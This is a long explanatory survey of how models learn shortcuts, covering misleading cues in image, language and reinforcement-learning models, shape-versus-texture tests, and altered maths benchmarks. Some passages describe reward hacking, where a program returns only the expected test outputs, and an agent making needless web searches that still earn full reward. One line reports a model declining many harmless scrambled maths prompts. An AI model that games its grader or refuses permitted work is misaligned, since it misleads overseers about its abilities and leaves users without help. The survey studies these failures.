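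Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) found the opposite in *Generative vs Discriminative?*. They had a language model rewrite film reviews, putting most positive ones into Gen Z slang and most negative ones into Shakespearean English. When style and sentiment were 90% correlated, the generative classifier (based on GPT-2) and the discriminative one (based on BERT) were both about 90% accurate overall. On the worst group, accuracy was close to 0 for the generative classifier and about 27% for the discriminative one.

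A model may misclassify a text because it has to account for all of it. Suppose a negative review contains 20 slang words, each 1.5 times as likely in a positive review, and one phrase that is 100 times as likely in a negative review. A model that treats every word as separate evidence multiplies 1.5 by itself 20 times and gets about 3,300 in favor of "positive". This outweighs the 100 in favor of "negative", so it classifies the review as positive. A perfect model of text would not make this error, because after a few slang words it would assign a higher probability to more slang under either label.

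GPT-2 and BERT differ in other ways too, so Kasa and colleagues also compared small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data. The generative network again did worse on the conflicting group, but this may be partly because it modeled each input value with a single bell curve, while the cue's values formed two clusters within each class. How the models produced their answers also mattered. On a set of online comments, models that had learned to generate text but predicted the label in a single step did much better on the worst group than models that scored the whole text under each label.

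Developers of large language models more often choose between fine-tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses responses that people have individually marked as good or bad. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared all three at Scale AI in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data, for example by putting an irrelevant date in the good answers but not the bad ones. With three Llama models and nine datasets, this produced 162 fine-tuned models.

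No method was best on every task. On questions about a document, supervised fine-tuning often scored 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that learning from preferences gives too much weight to whatever distinguishes good answers from bad ones, including a date. On school mathematics, DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning at both levels of contamination. Raising contamination from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but sometimes left it unchanged or raised it slightly. The study measured accuracy on ordinary questions and did not count how often wrong answers followed the planted pattern, so its results are better evidence of which method works best on flawed data than of which one learns shortcuts.

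### Reward training

In reward training, a model learns from its own attempts, so it can learn that a cue fails, but only if the cue fails during training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The reward was correct in every training level because it was given only for reaching the coin, but an agent that had learned to seek the coin would have earned the same reward as one that had learned to run to the end.

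Training on more levels of the same kind did not clearly teach the agent to seek the coin. For *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then placed the coins at random. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent heading for the end of a level will pick up some coins by accident, and the small difference between the two agents may only mean that the trained one was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

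More varied training levels helped. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Training had to include coins away from the end of the level, but not in every position.

The agent in *Spurious Tool Use*, which searched the web when a mathematical question carried answer tags, had the same problem. It was a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions, with a reward only for correct final answers. In each run, the researchers attached one irrelevant cue to all the questions of one kind, then tested the trained agent on mathematical questions with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web after training with a cue on the factual questions.

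| Cue | Harder mathematics, with cue | Without cue | School mathematics, with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Label resembling a web index entry | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| The label "reference" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

Testing only final answers could easily miss this. With the web index label, the agent searched on 40.1% of school mathematics questions, yet its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label. It could run an unnecessary search, ignore the result and still receive the full reward.

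Attaching cues that suggested programming to the mathematical questions had little effect on how often the agent ran code for factual ones. During training, its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy in mathematics had hardly changed. The researchers infer that an agent picks up a shortcut to a tool only after learning to use that tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since attaching the programming cues to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. If the inference about tool skill is right, agents could become more prone to such shortcuts as they become more capable, but it rests on two kinds of task and one run per condition.

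The researchers also varied how reliably the answer tags went with factual questions. At 100%, 90% and 80% reliability, the tags raised needless searches on the harder mathematics by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 points. At 70% and below, the increase was at most 2.1 points. Adding enough tagged mathematical questions thus removed most of the shortcut without changing the reward.

They proposed rewarding the choice of tool as well. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points for each unnecessary one, so a correct answer with one needless search earned 0.5 instead of 1. Needless searches fell to between 0.0% and 0.3% with all three cues, and accuracy did not fall overall. But these tests used only mathematical questions, where the agent never needed to search, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would also have passed them.

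### When the grader is wrong

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong rule even though its rewards were correct. A flawed grader, by contrast, rewards the wrong behaviour itself. For example, an agent rewarded for writing programs that pass three tests might write one that just returns the three expected outputs, which researchers call reward hacking.

A developer can tell the two problems apart by constructing a case where the suspected behaviour and the intended one differ, then checking which one the grader rewards. In CoinRun, moving the coin creates such a case. Running to the end no longer earns a reward, so further training on such levels would correct the agent. With the three tests, further training makes the problem worse. If genuine attempts pass 60% of the time and the trick always works, the trick earns more reward on every new task, however varied the tasks are. The developer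 has to repair the grader, for instance by using hidden tests that change each time.

The tool-using agent falls in between, because the original reward neither encouraged nor penalized needless searches. Adding a judge to penalize them fixes this, but the judge is another grader that can be wrong. If it labels a useful search unnecessary, the agent still loses 0.5 points, so searching increases its expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. An agent that could raise its chance from 40% to 80% by searching would then learn not to search.

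## Whether shortcuts fade as models and datasets grow

To find out whether scale removes shortcuts, researchers have to vary a model's size or its training data and measure how often the model relies on a misleading cue. The results are hard to compare, partly because "scale" can mean the number of parameters, the number of training examples or the variety of those examples. For instance, adding ten thousand X-rays from a hundred new hospitals increases variety much more than adding ten thousand from the same three hospitals, and it also weakens the link between any one hospital's equipment and the diagnosis.

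### Shape against texture

The picture of a cat with an elephant's skin comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, a 2019 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They made hundreds of pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. People almost always named the shape, while four image networks tended to name the texture.

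Researchers summarise such results as *shape bias*, the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was about 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that convolutional networks pick up short edges and how neighbouring edges relate, but apparently nothing about how the parts of an object fit together.

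Later models behaved more like people. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models in 2021 and found that those with the most training data made the most human-like errors, as Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues recount in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025). In 2023, a Google vision transformer with 22 billion parameters reached a shape bias of 87%. It had also trained on about four billion images, so we can't tell from its score whether the parameters or the images made the difference.

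### A preference for shape and an ability to see it

Shape bias ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports that when the pictures had no shading to suggest depth, five top networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. Their shape bias was therefore 35 / 62, or about 56%, much higher than their 35% accuracy on shape. People named the shape correctly 87% of the time. The researchers had told people, but not the networks, to go by shape. This can't explain the difference, because the networks would have scored only about 61% even if every texture answer had counted as a shape answer.

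Shape bias can also rise without the network getting better at recognizing shapes. If a network kept naming the shape in 35% of trials but named the texture in only 7%, its shape bias would rise from 56% to 83%.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, designed a test without this problem. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so local texture cannot distinguish them. A model gets credit only if it names both objects correctly. With nine possible objects, random guessing would get one pair in 81 right.

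In tests of 86 models, training on pictures with scrambled textures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The same was true of two other methods known to raise shape bias. Across all the models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Some of the reported progress on texture bias may therefore come from models using texture less, without getting better at recognizing shape.

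The best models came close to human scores, and their parameter count does not explain why. Two of the transformers had the same basic design, ViT-B/16, and nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs (76.35% and 74.96%). The first, trained on category labels, recognised both objects in 23.61% of the pairs, while the second, SigLIP, trained to match images with text, recognised both in 77.78%. The two also differed in the amount and variety of their training data, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the gap.

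Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2, a high-scoring model, achieved its score. When they prevented each patch of the image from exchanging information with patches more than one or two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply, especially when they did this in the middle layers. Blocking the exchange with nearby patches instead made almost no difference. The model evidently used the arrangement of distant parts, something Baker and colleagues had found missing in older networks.

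### Silhouettes and broken outlines

A study in the journal *iScience* in September 2026 suggests the opposite. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the detail but removed the large outline. No network fully reproduced the human pattern of results across these conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

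A network can have a shape bias of 87% and still fail on silhouettes. Cue-conflict pictures require it to favour shape over a misleading texture, whereas silhouettes have no such texture, and it may fail on them because it recognises outlines poorly. Some of those failures may come from a lack of ability rather than a shortcut, since photographs rarely show solid black objects. The larger networks may also have made progress, even though every network fell short of people.

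Lonnqvist and colleagues did measure progress with size. They broke the outlines of everyday objects into fragments and asked 50 people to choose among 12 categories, so guessing would score 8%. They tested hundreds of ready-made networks directly, then again after training a new final layer on 120 fragmented images for each condition. The curves they fitted imply roughly these scores:

| Share of fragments shown | People | Networks, tested directly | Networks with a new final layer |
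|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

Each added fragment helped people far more than it helped the networks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was an exception and came close to human accuracy without extra training.

They then added networks of their own, for a total of 1,038, with training sets ranging from a few hundred images to more than five billion. Accuracy on the fragmented objects had a correlation of 0.814 with training set size, but only 0.334 with the computation a network uses per image, a rough guide to the network's size. Squared, these correlations mean that the amount of data accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy and computation for 11%. However, networks with more training data also tended to use more computation, and a collection of five billion images is bound to be more varied than one of a million.

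Researchers disagree about how much of this depends on a network's design. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that texture bias is built into purely feed-forward convolutional networks and that more data will not fix it. The anagram results fit this argument, since the best models were all transformers, in which distant parts of an image can exchange information directly. But Lonnqvist and colleagues found that design mattered less than data on their task. They also trained a small convolutional network on ordinary photographs mixed with fragmented ones. It acquired a stronger shape bias than a larger network trained on scrambled textures, though it got slightly worse at full-colour pictures. Shape bias measures reliance on shape relative to texture, so Kayyam could reply that the small network had merely stopped relying on texture.

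Overall accuracy can hide the difference between these tests. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) found that recent vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on images and captions, matched or exceeded human accuracy. A model could match human accuracy overall and still be worse than people at recognizing silhouettes if most of the test images keep some local detail.

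### Effective robustness

Models that do better on same-distribution tests usually do better on shifted tests too, so a higher shifted score may only mean that the model is better in general. To account for this, Rohan Taori and colleagues in 2020 defined *effective robustness* as a model's accuracy on a shifted test minus the accuracy predicted from its same-distribution score. They estimated the prediction from the trend across many ordinary models.

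Suppose ordinary models that score 70% on the usual test score 50% on a shifted one, and those that score 80% score 62%. A straight line through these points predicts 56% for a model at 75%. If a new model scores 75% on the usual test and 70% on the shifted one, its effective robustness is 14 points. If enlarging an ordinary model raises its usual score from 70% to 80%, it gains 12 points on the shifted test, but its effective robustness stays at zero.

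CLIP, the OpenAI model that matches images with captions, did unusually well by this measure when it was released in 2021. Its largest version and an ordinary ResNet-101 both classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but CLIP recognised 60.2% of sketches of the same kinds of object, compared with 25.2% for the ResNet. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, including the number of training images (400 million), the use of captions and the training objective.

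Alex Fang and colleagues separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). They recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained a model on the captioned photographs using CLIP's training method. It was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy. A model they trained without captions on images from a large photo-sharing site was about as robust as one trained with the captions. They concluded that CLIP's more diverse training images were the main cause of its robustness, and that the captions, the training objective and the number of images contributed little or nothing.

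This is some of the best evidence on the effects of scale, because the experiments changed one factor at a time. It suggests that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. ImageNet contains few drawings, so a classifier trained on it can rely on photographic texture and make few errors. A collection from the wider web also contains drawings, toys and logos of the same objects, and a classifier that relies on texture will get many of them wrong.

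However, CLIP models do rely on some cues that hardly vary between sources. Qizhou Wang and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal (2024), which sorts photographs of each animal into those with a common background and those with an unusual one. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. Larger CLIP models and those trained on better-filtered images tended to lose less accuracy on unusual backgrounds, but adding more web images did not reliably help. That makes sense if polar bears appear on snow in almost every collection, because more photographs would then repeat the same correlation.

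Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models did. This comparison is less reliable because they chose the unusual backgrounds by checking where a CLIP model did badly, and such a test tends to be harder for other CLIP models than for different kinds of models.

Models that answer questions about pictures have the same problem with familiar objects. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of well-known things, such as by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked leading models of the time to count the legs or stripes. The models averaged about 17% accuracy, and most of their wrong answers gave the usual number. The usual number is correct for nearly every picture on the web, so training on more pictures of that kind would make the shortcut more dependable.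 Newer models may do better, but this is a clear case of broad training teaching the shortcut along with the skill.

### When a larger model relies on the cue more

More parameters can make a network rely more on shortcuts if they let it memorise the exceptions. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), using Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs. They trained increasingly large models, giving the rare groups extra weight. Once a model was big enough to get every training example right, enlarging it further improved average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy.

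An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 training images, the background points to the wrong answer in 50, and the bird is too unclear to identify in 100, spread proportionally across those 50 and the other 950. A large network can get every image right by using the background and memorising 50 exceptions, or by using the bird and memorising 100. Using the background requires less memorising, so training favours that rule. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, so it makes some errors under either rule. If training gives the 50 conflicting images as much total weight as the other 950, the weighted error is 50% for the background rule and about 10% for the bird rule, so the small network learns the bird.

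Sagawa and colleagues found that the harm from extra parameters disappeared when they discarded examples until the groups were equal in size. The finding applies most directly to networks trained repeatedly on a small dataset. Developers usually train a large language model on most of its text only a few times, so it has less opportunity to memorise exceptions. However, they often fine-tune it on small datasets afterwards.

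Language models can also pick up a shortcut from solved examples in the prompt, without further training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), Ruixiang Tang and colleagues inserted an irrelevant word into the examples with one label, then put that word into test questions whose right answer was a different label. Accuracy fell, and larger models were more likely to give the label paired with the word, probably because they were better at finding patterns in the prompt, intended or not. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

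Developers who fine-tune a model can also choose how many parameters to train. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to them, whose size depends on its rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, a rank-1 addition has 2,000 trainable parameters and a rank-64 addition has 128,000, compared with a million in the full table. In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a Brown University thesis, Mateos Salles (2026) planted irrelevant tokens, such as dates, in the training examples for one label and fine-tuned language models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters.

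In one experiment, every training example with a certain label contained a date. When Mateos Salles then added a single date to each of the 25,000 test reviews, the model gave that label to 24,686 of them. A model fine-tuned without the planted dates split the reviews 14,003 to 10,997 between the two labels.

In a harsher version, Mateos Salles added planted tokens to half the examples, at 10% of each text's token count. The table shows how many points higher accuracy was on test examples with the helpful cue than on clean ones.

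| Model | Parameters | Film reviews, rank 1 | Film reviews, rank 64 | Common-sense questions, rank 1 | Common-sense questions, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic, extra small | 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 | 9.49 | 9.96 |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 | 9.99 | 9.23 |
| Snowflake Arctic, large | 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 | 10.04 | 8.99 |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 | 4.60 | 8.76 |
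| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 | 9.88 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.45 | 2.98 |

Larger models mostly show smaller gaps, but this may not mean that they rely less on the cue, because a helpful cue can only raise accuracy on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose the cue appears in half of the reviews with one of the two labels, or a quarter of all reviews, and a model already gets 96% of that label right. Following the cue every time would correct the other 4% of that quarter, which would raise overall accuracy by only one point. The 8-billion-parameter model's gap of 0.95 on film reviews could therefore come from heavy reliance on the cue or from hardly any. Putting the cue on the wrong label and scoring each model size separately would show which is the case.

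Mateos Salles concludes that neither larger models nor longer training gives immunity to shortcuts. The effect of rank depended on how many tokens had been planted. A higher rank widened the gap when there was a single token and usually narrowed it when there were many. The proposed explanation is that one token in some of the examples is a simple pattern that any rank can represent, so extra capacity mainly strengthens it. When the tokens are everywhere, they no longer explain all the training answers, and a higher rank leaves capacity to learn the content too.

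Training against captions changed the outcome, and planted visual patterns did little harm when Mateos Salles fine-tuned CLIP on images containing them. The captions read "An image of a" followed by the category and never mentioned the pattern, so moving an image's representation towards the pattern would have made it match its caption less well. Web captions offer less protection, since a caption for a polar bear may well mention the snow. Patterns planted in a prompt's solved examples also did not mislead vision-language models, unlike the words Tang and colleagues planted in text prompts.

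### An experiment on scale alone

More varied training data has the best experimental support as a way to reduce shortcuts, for cues such as photographic texture that fail in other kinds of picture. Models trained on more data were better at recognising broken outlines, but their data was also more varied. Among CLIP models, those with more parameters lost less accuracy on unusual backgrounds. On Waterbirds, larger models lost more, in a setting where the networks could memorise the exceptions to the shortcut.

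To isolate the effect of scale, researchers could take random samples of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion images from one collection and train networks of three sizes on each, with the same objective and several random seeds. Random sampling would keep the share of conflicting examples constant. If that share were 1%, the smallest sample would contain 100,000 conflicting examples and the largest 10 million. The description-length account predicts that this increase in number could make the rule worth learning, even though the share stays the same.

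The cue should agree with the right answer in half the test images and disagree in the other half, and researchers should record whether each wrong answer follows the cue. A second set of networks could each be trained on 10 million images, drawn from one source, ten sources or a hundred. If reliance on the cue fell only in the second set, as the number of sources grew, the variety of sources would be responsible. If it fell in the first set as sample size or network size grew, scale alone would have weakened the shortcut.

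## Whether language models still answer correctly when questions are altered

If training on varied data makes models rely less on shortcuts, language models should still answer correctly after small changes to a question, because they train on more varied data than any image network. The best-known test of this is based on GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics word problems that need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. By 2024, the strongest models answered about 95% of its test questions correctly, but they might have memorised some of the questions or learned the habits of the people who wrote them.

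### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Conditions limit how the blanks can be filled, for example by requiring that a division give a whole number. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions that require the same steps as the originals. The researchers tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved problems first and having it write out its own steps.

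They also made the questions harder by adding clauses. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs 6 + 25 = $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second takes 25% off bills above $10, so the call costs $18.

Finally, they added clauses that sound relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

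| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

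Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching questions to patterns in their training data instead of reasoning. The three kinds of change don't support this conclusion equally well. A question with more clauses usually takes more steps, so any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will get fewer of them right. The researchers reply that accuracy fell faster with each added clause. The first extra clause left Phi-3 mini with 79% of its original accuracy, and the second left it with only 59% of that. However, the second clause sometimes added a different kind of step, such as a conditional discount, and the researchers acknowledge that a clause does not always add exactly one step.

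The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy much more, and showing models solved examples didn't fix the problem. In one test, the researchers gave models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, then asked the version with it. Several models did no better than before, although some weaker ones improved a lot.

### Whether new numbers lower the score

GPT-4o scored almost the same when the names and numbers in the mathematics questions were different. Most of the smaller models scored lower on the altered questions, and their scores varied from one set of these questions to another. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much.

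But scores on any 100-question test vary somewhat by chance. If a model had an independent 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on such tests would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the spread alone shows only that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

The comparison with the original questions has a similar weakness. Desi Ivanova and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the significance test treated each model's score on the 100 originals as exact. A score of 87 out of 100 has a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points either way. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who can solve a problem about Oliver can solve it about Sofia, so changing only the name should never turn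 a right answer into a wrong one. This is a reasonable ideal, and Gemma 2 9B did not meet it, but a solver who follows the intended rule and occasionally makes a mistake would not meet it either.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 open models, using a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. For each model, they fitted

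log(p / (1 − p)) = b + v·V + u_t,

where p is the chance of a right answer, b is a baseline, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u_t is the ease of template t. The quantity of interest is e^v, the factor by which a new version multiplies the odds of a right answer. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the factor was 0.23. If phi-2 had a 90% chance on an original question, with odds of 9 to 1, its odds on a new version would be about 2 to 1, or 67%. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the equation 2,000 times on random resamples of the templates.

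Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop. With 20 tests, one would expect about one such result by chance even if nothing had changed. After a correction for this, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scores fell, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 19 or more would fall about once in 50,000 tries. But the scores are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions were a little easier than their new versions, nearly every score would fall.

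The originals do seem to have been easier in that their numbers were smaller. Długosz and colleagues found larger numbers in the new versions, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so a question containing 44 and 58 scores 3.4, and one containing 144 and 258 scores 4.6. When they included this score in the equation, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

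Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic and considered it too accurate to explain the drops. Of the equations Gemma 2 9B wrote out, 98.9% were correct on the original collection and 98.3% on the new versions. In a solution with four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two percentage points, but the total drop in their results was about eight. Larger numbers may therefore explain part of the drop for this model, but probably not all of it.

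Other prompts gave more specific clues about why scores fell on the new versions. When phi-2 wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, its score on them rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, slightly above its score on the originals, so its main problem was evidently arithmetic. Rewording the solved examples did not remove Gemma 2B's drop, but starting them with a list of the given quantities did, which suggests that the model had trouble tracking what each number referred to. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, the drop appeared only with the original prompt, and Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

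So the new names and numbers probably did expose some shortcuts or memorised questions, but in fewer models than the original study implied. The re-evaluation covers only models with up to 27 billion parameters, none of them recent. Some scores also differ greatly between the two studies. Mirzadeh and colleagues report 79.1% on the new versions for both the basic and the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B, while Długosz and colleagues measured 61.1% for the basic model and 82.6% for the instruction-trained one.

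### Clauses that might matter after all

The irrelevant clauses raise a different issue, because school problems rarely include a detail for no reason. A reader may wonder why a question mentions five small kiwis, and a model might subtract them because it treats the clause as a hint.

In March 2026, researchers repeated this part of the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, of which 945 were usable. Scores on these questions fell by about as much as in the original study.

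Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each of the 945 clauses was truly irrelevant, and accepted only 117. One accepted clause offered a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. In one rejected clause, some of a basketball player's three-point baskets were later counted as two-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117 accepted questions, accuracy fell by no more than two points, and the drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

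With 117 questions and an accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about four points. A small effect is still possible, but a 30-point drop would have shown in the results. Many of the errors on the full set must therefore have come from clauses that a sensible reader might take into account.

The result is weaker evidence about the original questions, because the new clauses may be different. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and accepted 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. Their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either judge. Both judges were language models, and if such models share a tendency to treat irrelevant details as important, they would reject exactly the clauses that reveal it. Human judges would avoid this problem.

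Some of the original errors are also hard to explain as reasonable readings of the question. One question asks how much Liam should pay now for school supplies that total $291 at current prices, and its final clause says that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. Last year's prices don't affect what Liam pays now, and a model that treats any percentage as a discount is using a shortcut.

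### Scrambled competition problems

School problems had become too easy for leading models by 2026. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used the 2024 problems from AIME, a competition for strong American school students. They altered the text in 14 ways without changing the mathematics, told the model exactly how to undo each change, and asked it to restore and solve the problem.

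One alteration put "not not" before adjectives and numbers, and another swapped terms for their opposites and supplied a list of definitions. Others reversed the order of the words or the letters within each word, mixed two problems together, or wrote the text in a grid that had to be read in a zigzag. Accuracy fell by an average of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the leading models of early 2026, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 55% for Nemotron-7B, which are open models.

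Claude Opus 4.6 lost 41.7%, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model declining to process many of the scrambled prompts. A declined question is a failure for the user, but it doesn't show how the model would have solved the problem.

The results suggest that much of the loss in accuracy came from difficulty reading the altered text. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' conclusion that the open models' reasoning depends too much on standard formatting. Gemini solved 98% of the problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1% on the same two tests. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must have come from reading the text. Language models receive text as tokens, which makes it hard for them to follow single letters down a column. The models did relatively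 well with the word replacements, which leave the text readable in the usual direction.

An experimenter could distinguish reading errors from reasoning errors by scoring the restored problem and the final answer separately. If a model can solve the ordinary version of a problem, but restores the altered version perfectly and then fails to solve it, the unusual presentation has affected its reasoning. If the model never restores the problem, the test doesn't measure its mathematical ability.

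Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy fell for all the open models, which ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and for Claude Opus 4.6. They infer that a model's earlier work interferes with its later work. This weakness differs from relying on a shortcut, because the problems contained no misleading cue.

### Sentence patterns in place of subject matter

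A model can also use grammar as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "France" when asked where Paris is. It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless sentence with a similar grammatical pattern. If questions about places usually follow one pattern in the training data and questions about food another, a model could learn to infer the topic from the pattern.

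To test this, researchers further trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 short statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. The statements for each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had their own sequence of parts of speech. The researchers then changed the statements and measured how often the models still gave the paired answer.

| Change to the statement | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
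|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Words with the opposite meaning, same pattern | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Random words, same pattern | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning, new pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern from another kind of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

The models did about as well with opposite words as with the original ones, so their answers depended little on meaning. But the sentence pattern alone was not enough for them to answer correctly. Accuracy was low with random words, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is unusual. Larger models did better on paraphrases, but not on statements that used the sentence pattern of another kind of fact.

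This last result is less damaging than it looks. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral statements, saying only that one thing was associated with another, so that the words would not give away the subject. But Paris is associated with the Seine and the Eiffel Tower as well as with France. During training, the pattern was one of the few signs of which association was intended, so it was reasonable to use it. The experiment shows that models can learn such a cue, but sentences with a clearly stated question would better test whether models rely on it over the meaning of the words.

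The researchers also looked for the effect in finished models, using a collection of instructions with fixed templates. They replaced words with synonyms in the instructions for judging whether a tweet was positive or negative. GPT-4o scored 69% with instructions they classed as familiar and 36% with the rest. OLMo 2 7B scored 85% and 48%.

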